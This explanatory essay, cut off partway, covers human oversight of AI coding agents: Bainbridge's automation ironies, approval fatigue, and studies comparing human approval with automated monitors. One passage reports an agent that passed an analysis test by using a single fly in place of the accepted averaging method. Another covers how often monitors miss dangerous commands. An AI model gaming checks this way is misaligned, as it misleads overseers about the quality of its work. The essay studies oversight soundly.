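# Human oversight of increasingly capable AI systems, and whether automation makes it more critical

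## What human oversight is, and how automation changes the overseer's job

Human oversight is the work of monitoring an automated system, judging what it does, and stopping, correcting or overriding it when needed. In a chemical plant or a cockpit, the overseer is a trained operator. With AI products, the overseer is often the user, who wants a task done and also has to supervise the software doing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is about this double role. Engineers and psychologists have argued since at least the early 1980s about whether better automation makes the overseer more or less necessary, and the spread of AI has reopened the argument.

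A developer's use of a coding agent shows what oversight involves in an ordinary case. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools it is connected to. A coding agent's tools let it read and edit files and run commands. The developer asks the agent to make a shop's order page list purchases by date. The agent proposes a plan, and the developer agrees. The agent edits two files and then shows a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before it runs. The developer approves. A few minutes later, the agent reports that it has finished. The developer opens the page, sees this month's orders in the right sequence and accepts the change.

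Even in a job this small, the developer has four things to do. The developer has to know the system, meaning what this agent tends to get wrong and what it can reach on the computer. They also have to observe it, by seeing which files it changed and what the command did. Then they have to judge whether the work is right and, if it isn't, intervene by refusing a step, stopping the agent or undoing the change. Judging takes more than a look at the page. If the shop's database stores dates as text with the day first, an alphabetical sort puts the orders within any single month in the right sequence but scrambles them across months, so 1 December comes before 30 November. Nobody would notice on the fifteenth of the month. This is a silent failure, an error that raises no alarm and leaves the result looking correct.

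In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a real case they observed in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on its own routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's procedure.

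Passi and Singh list four requirements for oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. By control they mean the power to direct how the agent works, for instance by limiting its tools and data or forbidding some actions. Judging should be on the list too. The fly result counted as a success until someone asked whether the method was sound, and the ability to pause the agent would not have prompted that question.

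### Degrees of automation

How much of this falls to the overseer depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, traces scales of automation to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a later example. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the single scale by separating four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different extent. A collision-warning system, for example, can do all the detection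 but leave the steering to the driver. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

For the overseer, the change runs roughly like this:

| The person's job | What the machine does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Nothing beyond what an ordinary tool does | Flying by hand; writing code in a plain editor |
| Doing it with suggestions | Offers information or drafts, which have no effect until the person uses them | A chatbot's draft of a letter; code completion |
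| Approving steps | Plans and acts, but waits for consent before certain actions | An agent that shows permission prompts |
| Watching | Acts without waiting, while the person follows along and can stop it | An autopilot in level flight; an agent whose user reads its log as it works |
| Stepping in only when something goes wrong | Acts alone and raises an alarm or asks for help if it runs into trouble | A plant with automatic alarms; an agent working overnight |

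Chatbots belong mostly in the table's second row. Mitchell and colleagues note that a basic chatbot produces a single output in response to a query, and the person then decides whether to use it. Autopilots belong further down because they changed the pilot's job. Pilots must now monitor systems for possible failures, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. A pilot can still return to a higher row by switching the autopilot off.

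An AI agent has no fixed level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a single agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. As an operator, the user does the searching, and the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on demand. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent, and either can take on any part of it. As a consultant, the user gives direction when asked, while the agent leads. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential action, which is less contact than approving every command. As an observer, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues conclude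 that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can make even a very capable agent stop and ask before every action.

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or modified files (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An automated check is software that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. A developer on one of those plans who assigned the order-page task today might see no permission prompts.

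### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The rows of the table differ in when the overseer gets to act, and this matters at least as much as how often.

In an arrangement usually called a human in the loop, a person must approve or correct steps before they take effect, and so can prevent harm outright. For example, payment software may prepare transfers but send none until a clerk confirms them. Writers often use the phrase more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three separate traditions, in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and in machine learning it can mean only that people label data. The weakness of step-by-step approval is that the overseer sees the work in fragments. A command that deletes a folder may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the agent put in the folder ten steps earlier.

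Monitoring happens while the system is running. The agent does not wait for approval, so a person who spots a mistake can prevent the next step but not the one that just ran. Overseers need to catch mistakes early, because a wrong assumption can spread through everything the agent does afterwards. Some users still come to prefer monitoring. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported on a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions. Experienced users approved fewer individual actions and let the agent run longer, for more than forty minutes in the longest sessions, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. So a fall in approvals does not by itself show that people have stopped overseeing the agent, since they may have switched from approving its actions to monitoring them.

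Someone who reviews the work afterwards is under no time pressure and can see the whole result. They can do less about a mistake, though, since they may be able to recover a file but can't take back a sent email. They also have to decide what to check. A reviewer who checked only the output would have approved the fly analysis, but checking the procedure can require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to say which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce the names of two cities.

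Overseers can also act before the work begins, by setting limits on time, tools or files and by correcting the plan. Passi and Singh call this steering. Steering requires the user to foresee what might go wrong, which is hard for someone who has not done the task before.

### How overseers lose their grip

Much of the research on automation concerns what happens to people in the lower rows, and it has its own vocabulary.

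The central term is situation awareness, a person's current grasp of what the system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. A pilot has situation awareness if they know that the autopilot has begun to descend, that the descent is early, and that the aircraft will soon be too low for the hills ahead. People pick up much of this awareness when they do a task themselves, but have to make an effort to get it when they supervise. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, found the same difficulty in studies of programmers. Some who had to debug AI-generated code could not use their usual intuition about where the fault might be, and ended up rewriting the code or giving up on it.

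Situation awareness matters most at a takeover, when a person must resume control of, or responsibility for, work the machine was doing. A pilot must take over when the autopilot disconnects in a storm, and a user must take over when an AI agent stops halfway through moving a database, leaving some records in the old location and some in the new.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has long worked well. For example, a night operator has become complacent if they stop checking a gauge that has read normal for a year, and so miss the night it drifts. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring the tendency, lists three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. By this standard, an operator who rarely checks a system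 that never fails is not complacent, or at least cannot be shown to be. Complacency is more likely with very reliable systems. Operators whose equipment fails once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance that it will fail at all, according to the article on autopilots and mind wandering. A related problem with AI agents is approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as they answer many permission prompts.

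Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, as when a recruiter ranks a weaker candidate first because the software did. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a somewhat wider formal definition by Mosier and colleagues. It covers errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. Errors of omission overlap with complacency, and researchers do not always distinguish the two.

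Deskilling happens more slowly. People lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have given them practice. A junior developer who has always had an agent write database queries may never learn to write one, and will then struggle to tell a good query from a bad one.

### From control rooms to language models

Most of these worries appear in a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about the process industries, where operators in a control room oversee a continuous or batch process, though it also takes examples from aircraft flight decks. Automation in the plants was usually partial. Normal running and shut-down might be automatic, for instance, while people still handled start-up and anything abnormal. The operators' remaining job was to monitor the automatic system and, if it did not work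 properly, either call someone more experienced or take over themselves. Some operators disliked this job. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge distinguishes failures in these settings by their speed. A pressurised-water nuclear reactor can go wrong within seconds, too fast for any person to respond, so the response has to be automatic. Some processes can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Simple processes can just be shut down, unlike an aircraft in flight. The paper's best-known claim, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be, concerns systems in which a person still has to step in.

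Language models brought the question back because they automate desk work. Simkute and colleagues describe a shift from producing to evaluating, in which programmers spend long periods checking code that a model has written. Some have compared this to proofreading. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley drew the parallel for AI more broadly, arguing that the old warnings still hold and that AI adds difficulties of its own, including limitations that are hard to see. Agents make the job even more like control-room work, since the system now acts while a person supervises. The parallel is limited because Bainbridge's operators had training, alarms and a shift rota, and were paid to watch the process, while the developer with the order page has other things to do.

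### Three views of the overseer's future

Some argue, following Bainbridge, that the human matters more as automation advances, because machines take the routine cases and leave people with the ones nobody has managed to automate.

Another view is that automated checks should replace human approval. Anthropic takes this position for its coding agent's everyday actions, but still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers).

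A third view is that people can oversee well if designers and employers reorganise the work around them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly.

These views can overlap. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, think both that human oversight of agents is critical and that its present design is failing. But the views lead to different products and jobs, and the choice among them depends largely on four factual questions. Do people cope worse with failures as automation increases? Do they lose the skills that oversight needs? Do current language model interfaces leave users unprepared to step in? And can people judge work beyond their own ability?

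## The view that more automation makes the human more important

Bainbridge wrote after operator errors had contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States, and managers, designers and regulators had responded by calling for systems without operators. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counts Bainbridge among the researchers who explained why this would make matters worse. Strauch, who investigated transport accidents for the US government, thinks Jens Rasmussen's work influenced Bainbridge's paper most. Rasmussen traced operators' errors to the difficulty of their tasks and to their skill and experience. Bainbridge applied similar thinking to automated plants, asking what job the operator has left once the automation is running.

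### The argument in steps

Bainbridge did not number the steps of the argument, but the paper supports this reconstruction:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they can specify in advance.
2. The operator keeps the leftover tasks, including the job of taking over when the automatic system fails.
3. Takeovers are rare and come when something has already gone wrong, so they are harder than the operator's old routine work.
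4. Handling them well takes practice, current knowledge of the process, and attention.
5. Operators used to get all of these by running the process themselves, and automation puts an end to that.
6. The operator is therefore badly prepared for the work that remains. Because the most reliable systems offer the fewest chances to practise, they may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge says the tasks that automation leaves to the operator are an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. Designers who think of operators as unreliable make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. People who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them.

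Operators need practice because controlling a process is partly a physical skill. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly from one level of output to another with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may perform more like a novice when taking over. They may start the process swinging and then be unable to tell whether a fault or their own handling is the cause.

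Strauch found a close match in a cruise ship accident. The captain and staff captain had engaged an automatic navigation system with the wrong setting for the sea conditions, and the ship began to wander. To silence the alarms, they raised the system's steering limit. Soon afterwards they left the second mate in charge of the bridge. When the turns grew worse, the second mate switched to manual steering, which is the usual advice for an unfamiliar situation. That made the swings larger, until the ship leaned over by 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. The second mate knew nothing about the settings and might have struggled even with excellent steering skills, so lack of practice may not have been the main problem.

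Operators need long-term knowledge of how a plant behaves and short-term knowledge of its current state, called situation awareness. They gain the long-term knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. To gain situation awareness, manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over and get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to a sudden failure has no such period and must act on very little information.

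Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to one side, and the autopilot increased its correction until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The forces of the dive dragged out the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft enough for the pilots to regain control seconds before it would have hit the sea.

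The paper separately argues that people can hardly check a computer's decisions if they gave it those decisions because their own judgement was inadequate. The steps above do not depend on this argument.

The conclusion about training follows from how often a plant fails. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, but operators of a plant that almost never fails get practice only if the company provides simulators or periods of manual control. Companies have often done the reverse. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) point out in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that Boeing insisted pilots moving from earlier 737s to the 737 MAX needed no further training. In two fatal accidents, software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. Strauch notes that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 told its pilots to fly with full automation as much as possible and discouraged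 even occasional manual flying.

### What "more critical" can mean

People who say that automation makes the human more critical may mean any of three things. The first is that each remaining intervention matters more. A pilot, for example, uses the controls less often, but more depends on what they do each time. The second is that the total amount of harm that depends on the human over a year is greater. The third is that an organisation has to spend more on preparing the human.

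Bainbridge's argument supports the claim that each intervention matters more, but part of the increase comes only from averaging. Suppose an operator used to make a hundred adjustments a week, one of which prevented an accident, and automation now makes the other ninety-nine. The operator's actions are more important on average, but they still prevent just one accident a week. The real change is that the operator is now less likely to get that one adjustment right.

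The steps also support the claim about preparation, provided it means only that readiness costs more. Operators used to get practice by doing the job, and now somebody has to pay for it. Whether it is worth the money depends on how often the fault happens and how much damage it would do. Preparing a crew for a fault that happens once in a hundred years costs at least as much as preparing it for one that happens every year, and prevents a hundredth as many accidents. The company should still pay if the fault would destroy a city, but probably not if it would spoil a batch of paint.

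The claim about total harm does not follow from the steps, because total harm also depends on how much people use the system, how serious its failures are and how fast its failure rate falls.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these quantities combine:

uncaught failures = actions × failure rate × share not caught

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Actions | Failure rate | Failures | Share caught | Uncaught failures |
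|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better system, ten times the use | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Better system, same use | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 20% | 4 |

If a company adopts the better system, which fails a tenth as often, and gives it ten times as much work, the overseer still faces 50 failures. But these are now spread among ten times as many actions, and the overseer catches 10 of them instead of 40, so the number of uncaught failures rises from 10 to 40. With the old level of attention, it would have stayed at 10.

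A company that keeps to 1,000 actions is better off even though its overseer catches a smaller share of failures. If the overseer stopped looking altogether, all 5 failures would get through, which is still half the number that got through originally. An overseer who used to miss 20% of failures can at worst miss five times that share, which isn't enough to cancel a tenfold gain in reliability. If the overseer catches 20%, use has to grow beyond 2,500 actions before more than 10 failures get through.

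The limit is much higher where people are very good at catching failures. If an overseer goes from missing one failure in a hundred to missing all of them, the share missed rises a hundredfold, which would more than cancel a fiftyfold gain in reliability. So the argument is strongest in fields where skilled people already catch nearly every failure.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do, so the formula needs to include the harm from each uncaught failure. Suppose each uncaught failure of the old system costs $100, so the ten cost $1,000 in total. The company keeps the better system at 1,000 actions but trusts it with bigger jobs, and each uncaught failure now costs $1,000. The four that get through cost $4,000, four times the old total, even though the number of actions hasn't grown.

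The total harm that depends on the human therefore grows only if increased use, higher stakes and less effective error-catching together outweigh the gain in reliability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar balance in companies that use AI for AI research. It defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. More output and more consequential decisions increase the need, while fewer AI errors reduce it. Automation could also free researchers to do more checking, or lead companies to employ fewer researchers.

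Chan and colleagues do not predict whether the gap will widen or narrow. They want companies to measure it, partly because there is little evidence on how often errors introduced by AI get past human reviewers. Growth in AI use is easier to establish. Google says AI was generating half of its new code by early 2026.

### Why the share caught might fall

The worked example assumes that people catch a smaller share of failures as the machine improves. The usual explanation is complacency, but a sensible person might do the same. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI-written drafts. The longer the worker searches a draft without finding an error, the less likely another minute is to reveal one, so the worker stops when more checking is no longer likely to be worth the effort.

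In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that gets out takes 600. The model implies that if the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, the worker should check each draft for about twelve minutes and will catch about 92% of the errors. If a better AI gets 2% wrong, the worker should check for about four minutes and will catch about 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Once the AI's own error rate falls below that level, checking takes more time than it saves, and any further improvement in quality comes from the AI alone.

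A worker who catches a smaller share of errors may therefore be using good judgement. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. Ten times as many drafts still means ten times as many escaped errors. Higher stakes have less effect, because the worker responds by checking for longer. If an escaped error becomes ten times as damaging, a worker facing a 10% error rate doubles the checking time to about 24 minutes, and the expected damage per draft stays equivalent to roughly five minutes of time.

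The harm comes from trusting the AI too much. A worker who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is can let through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none.

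The worker in the model never gets tired or bored, and can search with full effort for as long as the costs justify it. Bainbridge argued that people can't sustain that kind of attention while watching a system in which little happens.

### How the paper became a slogan

Bainbridge presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982, published a revised version in 1983, and republished it as a book chapter in 1987. According to Strauch, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing it by November 2016. A 1980 paper on flight-deck automation by Wiener and Curry, which raised many of the same worries, had 564 citations. Strauch suggests that the earlier paper may have had less influence because it dealt only with aviation, and perhaps because people were more willing to listen in 1983.

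The paper's best-known sentence is more cautious than its reputation. Bainbridge wrote only that the operator's contribution "may be" more crucial, which allows for exceptions. She also had more in mind than catching failures. Just before the "may be" sentence, she quotes Bibby and colleagues' observation that even highly automated power networks need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement.

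Later authors have often stated the claim more firmly. Hollnagel and Dekker leave out "may be" and state that the operator's contribution would be more crucial. Endsley, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, credits Bainbridge with showing that automation makes the human's job more crucial and more difficult. Mitchell and colleagues attribute a different claim to the 1983 paper, that the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness degrade. This claim concerns operators' readiness, and experiments can test it. Showing that operators also become more important requires facts about use, stakes and reliability.

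Strauch's main evidence that the problem persists is a series of accidents, including three in which pilots left airspeed to an automatic system and did not notice when the speed went wrong. In 1984 a DC-10 landed at New York about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed from a selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed, killing nine people. In the San Francisco crash of 2013, which killed three, the system had stopped controlling the speed after one of the pilots reduced thrust by hand. Nothing had malfunctioned, but neither the pilots nor their instructors knew the system could do this.

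Strauch finds it significant that the same mistake recurred over three decades, even though airlines and regulators worldwide read accident reports and change their training in response. These cases show that the problem is real and hard to fix through training, but not how common it is, because Strauch picked them to illustrate the argument, and flights on which the same equipment prevented an accident don't produce accident reports.

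### The argument applied to AI

Endsley calls the psychological part of the argument the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Endsley counts longer periods of use and longer sequences of tasks as more automation. By that measure, moving from a chatbot to an agent is a large increase even if the underlying model stays the same.

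Endsley adds five ironies specific to AI. One is that AI is still not very intelligent, so people will have to keep correcting it. Endsley wrote this in 2023 about systems such as the early ChatGPT, and it is now badly out of date. Chan and colleagues report that by early 2026 the head of Anthropic was saying that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed almost all their coding to AI.

The other four ironies can arise with any AI that sometimes makes mistakes, and Endsley expects them to get worse as AI improves. Systems that learn from data are harder to understand than systems that follow written rules, and they can change, so users who have learned the weaknesses of one version may be wrong about the next. People also compensate less for the weaknesses of a more capable system, partly because they judge their own situation awareness badly. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley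 cites, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot had improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Biases from the training data are hard to see. Answers in fluent, confident prose may also lack signs that help people decide how far to trust them, such as a named source.

The opacity of learned systems adds a difficulty to the older argument. The operator of a 1983 plant could in principle learn the controller's rules and then keep in practice. Even the developers of a learned system often don't know which features of a situation it responds to, so practicing the task may not be enough for an overseer to regain an understanding of the system.

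Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", through both approval fatigue, which can set in within a session, and deskilling, which takes much longer. Overseeing does cause approval fatigue, but deskilling seems to come from handing over the work, and much of the research they cite for it concerns people who use AI to write or think for them. A programmer who reviewed an agent's code but also wrote their own every day might get tired of reviewing, but would have little reason to lose their programming skills.

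Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version. Training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which the next user finds even harder to examine critically. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approvals that users give without checking the plan. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and give no evidence that it has made a deployed agent harder to oversee.

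Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This difference makes the user's task harder, but people may still learn to do it. The habits of experienced Claude Code users, described earlier, look like some kind of adaptation.

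### Where the argument is weak

The argument's first step fits modern AI badly. A language model learns from examples, and it can do many things, such as summarising a contract or repairing a program, for which no designer could have written the rules. Endsley's account suggests replacing this step with the claim that machine learning works well in situations that resemble its training data and less well in new ones. The cases left to the human would then still be unusual, as Bainbridge supposed, but nobody has identified them in advance. An operator in 1983 knew that start-up was manual, whereas the user of an AI agent may not know that a task is beyond the agent until the result turns out to be wrong.

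Not all agents leave people with rare and difficult work, either. An agent that asks permission for every command gives its user a stream of mostly routine decisions, which is tiring for different reasons. The argument fits better when an agent works alone for hours and asks for help only when stuck.

A larger limitation is that the argument covers only systems that still need a person. Bainbridge accepted this and left simple shutdowns and very fast failures to the machine. If a fast failure would have unacceptable consequences and engineers could not provide a reliable automatic response, she thought they should not build the plant. Endsley likewise writes that the old problems remain for as long as people need to correct the AI's deficiencies.

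Bainbridge nevertheless expected that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems. She wrote that automating every mode of operation might cost more than the product was worth, and that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. Cheaper automation weakens the first reason. Public opposition explains why there would be a person in the control room, but not whether that person could do the job. Strauch similarly argues that developers cannot promise a system without faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding operators. That prediction may well be right, but a person isn't necessarily the best remedy for a machine that sometimes fails. One would have to show that the person does better than a second machine, or than stopping the system. If automation leaves people as badly prepared as Bainbridge says, her premises are also a reason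 to look for an alternative to a person.

Automation does not always take away practice, knowledge and attention. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, list six pitfalls of automation, including loss of situation awareness and deskilling. They link all six to traded control, in which a person hands over a task and later takes it back. In haptic shared control, the driver keeps steering while the car applies a guiding force to the wheel, so the driver has less to adjust to when something goes wrong.

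De Winter and colleagues found that automated driving sometimes improved situation awareness even when the driver handed over control completely, because drivers with a reason to stay attentive could focus more on the road. They also describe the experimental evidence for deskilling as scarce. Bainbridge herself cites a study in which pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but planned more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

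Finally, better machines can more than make up for people getting worse at catching errors, and something like this seems to have happened in commercial aviation. According to Strauch, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge's paper came out. When he wrote in 2017, the country's latest fatal airline accidents had been in 2013 and 2009. In roughly the two decades before that, US airlines had replaced almost all their aircraft with highly automated ones. Strauch thinks accidents have also become rarer in chemical refineries and nuclear power stations.

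Strauch attributes the improvement to better equipment, such as warnings of nearby terrain and of aircraft on a collision course, and to better procedures, safety oversight and training. These causes can't be separated using the record, and some of the improvement may come from companies doing what Bainbridge recommended. The record does show that total harm can fall while automation increases, even when pilots keep making the mistakes she described.

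## The view that automated checks should replace human approval

People who want to replace human approval with automated checks accept Bainbridge's point that nobody stays alert through hours in which almost nothing goes wrong, and conclude that software should do the monitoring. In practice, they mostly propose having an automated check, often a second AI model, answer permission prompts and refer requests to the user only in exceptional cases. The user still sets the task and can stop the agent or review the result.

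A user who reads a request carefully may well judge it better than software does, because they know what they wanted. The case for automated checks rests on the more typical user, who is answering the ninetieth prompt of the afternoon and whose click may not protect anything.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not by itself show that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated check for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, and an automated check does not get bored.

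How users avoid the prompts is more telling. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with all prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's part in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Some users accept that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

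Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% did so, compared with 43% of the others. This association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably doesn't arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents.

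These habits are self-reported, and the reasons for them may vary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests fatigue and deadline pressure as reasons. A long run of approvals therefore doesn't prove that the user has come to trust the agent.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how often people stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the normal request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands.

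The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this test, having a person review commands after the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, so they did worst where they could have been most useful. The 5% figure rests on six cases. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that, even with the check, 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone through.

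Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well at any point. The drop among testers is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason the overall rate was low, because even fresh testers approved the command about 83% of the time.

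People let through 910 of the commands and the check let through 116, about an eighth as many. By the formula from the earlier worked example, replacing the typical tester with the check would reduce the number of dangerous commands that run unless agents attempted about eight times as many. Anthropic says that teams using its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase, though agents may also be taking on riskier jobs.

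Anthropic sells Claude Code, and these results support a change that makes the product more convenient and lets it run longer. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Someone who assumes a test machine is disposable might reasonably approve a command they would refuse on their employer's server. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier result partly addresses this last objection. In March 2026, Anthropic ran an earlier version of the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

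People have done much better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. One group approved or refused all 18 of its actions, each described in plain language. Seven of these actions, such as reading the person's bank transactions, went beyond the task, and the group blocked 59.6% of them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Those who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the malicious requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps stopped about 68%. Those who saw the same facts arranged more clearly stopped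 76%, though the increase from 68% could be chance.

| Study | Requests that people ought to have refused | Share they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a session, sometimes after more than 50 others | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |

So 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human ability. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that people look harder when bad requests are common. Bad requests are rare in ordinary work, and Anthropic's test is the most realistic of the three in that respect.

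Some support for automated checks also comes from outside the companies that sell agents. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless until one knows what came before. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the report with raw invoice data. A person reviewing the request would have to remember or reconstruct those steps, whereas software can keep a record of them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that detected 89.2% of 120 violations in simulated tasks. When they let it block actions, the share of runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

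### Harm in real sessions

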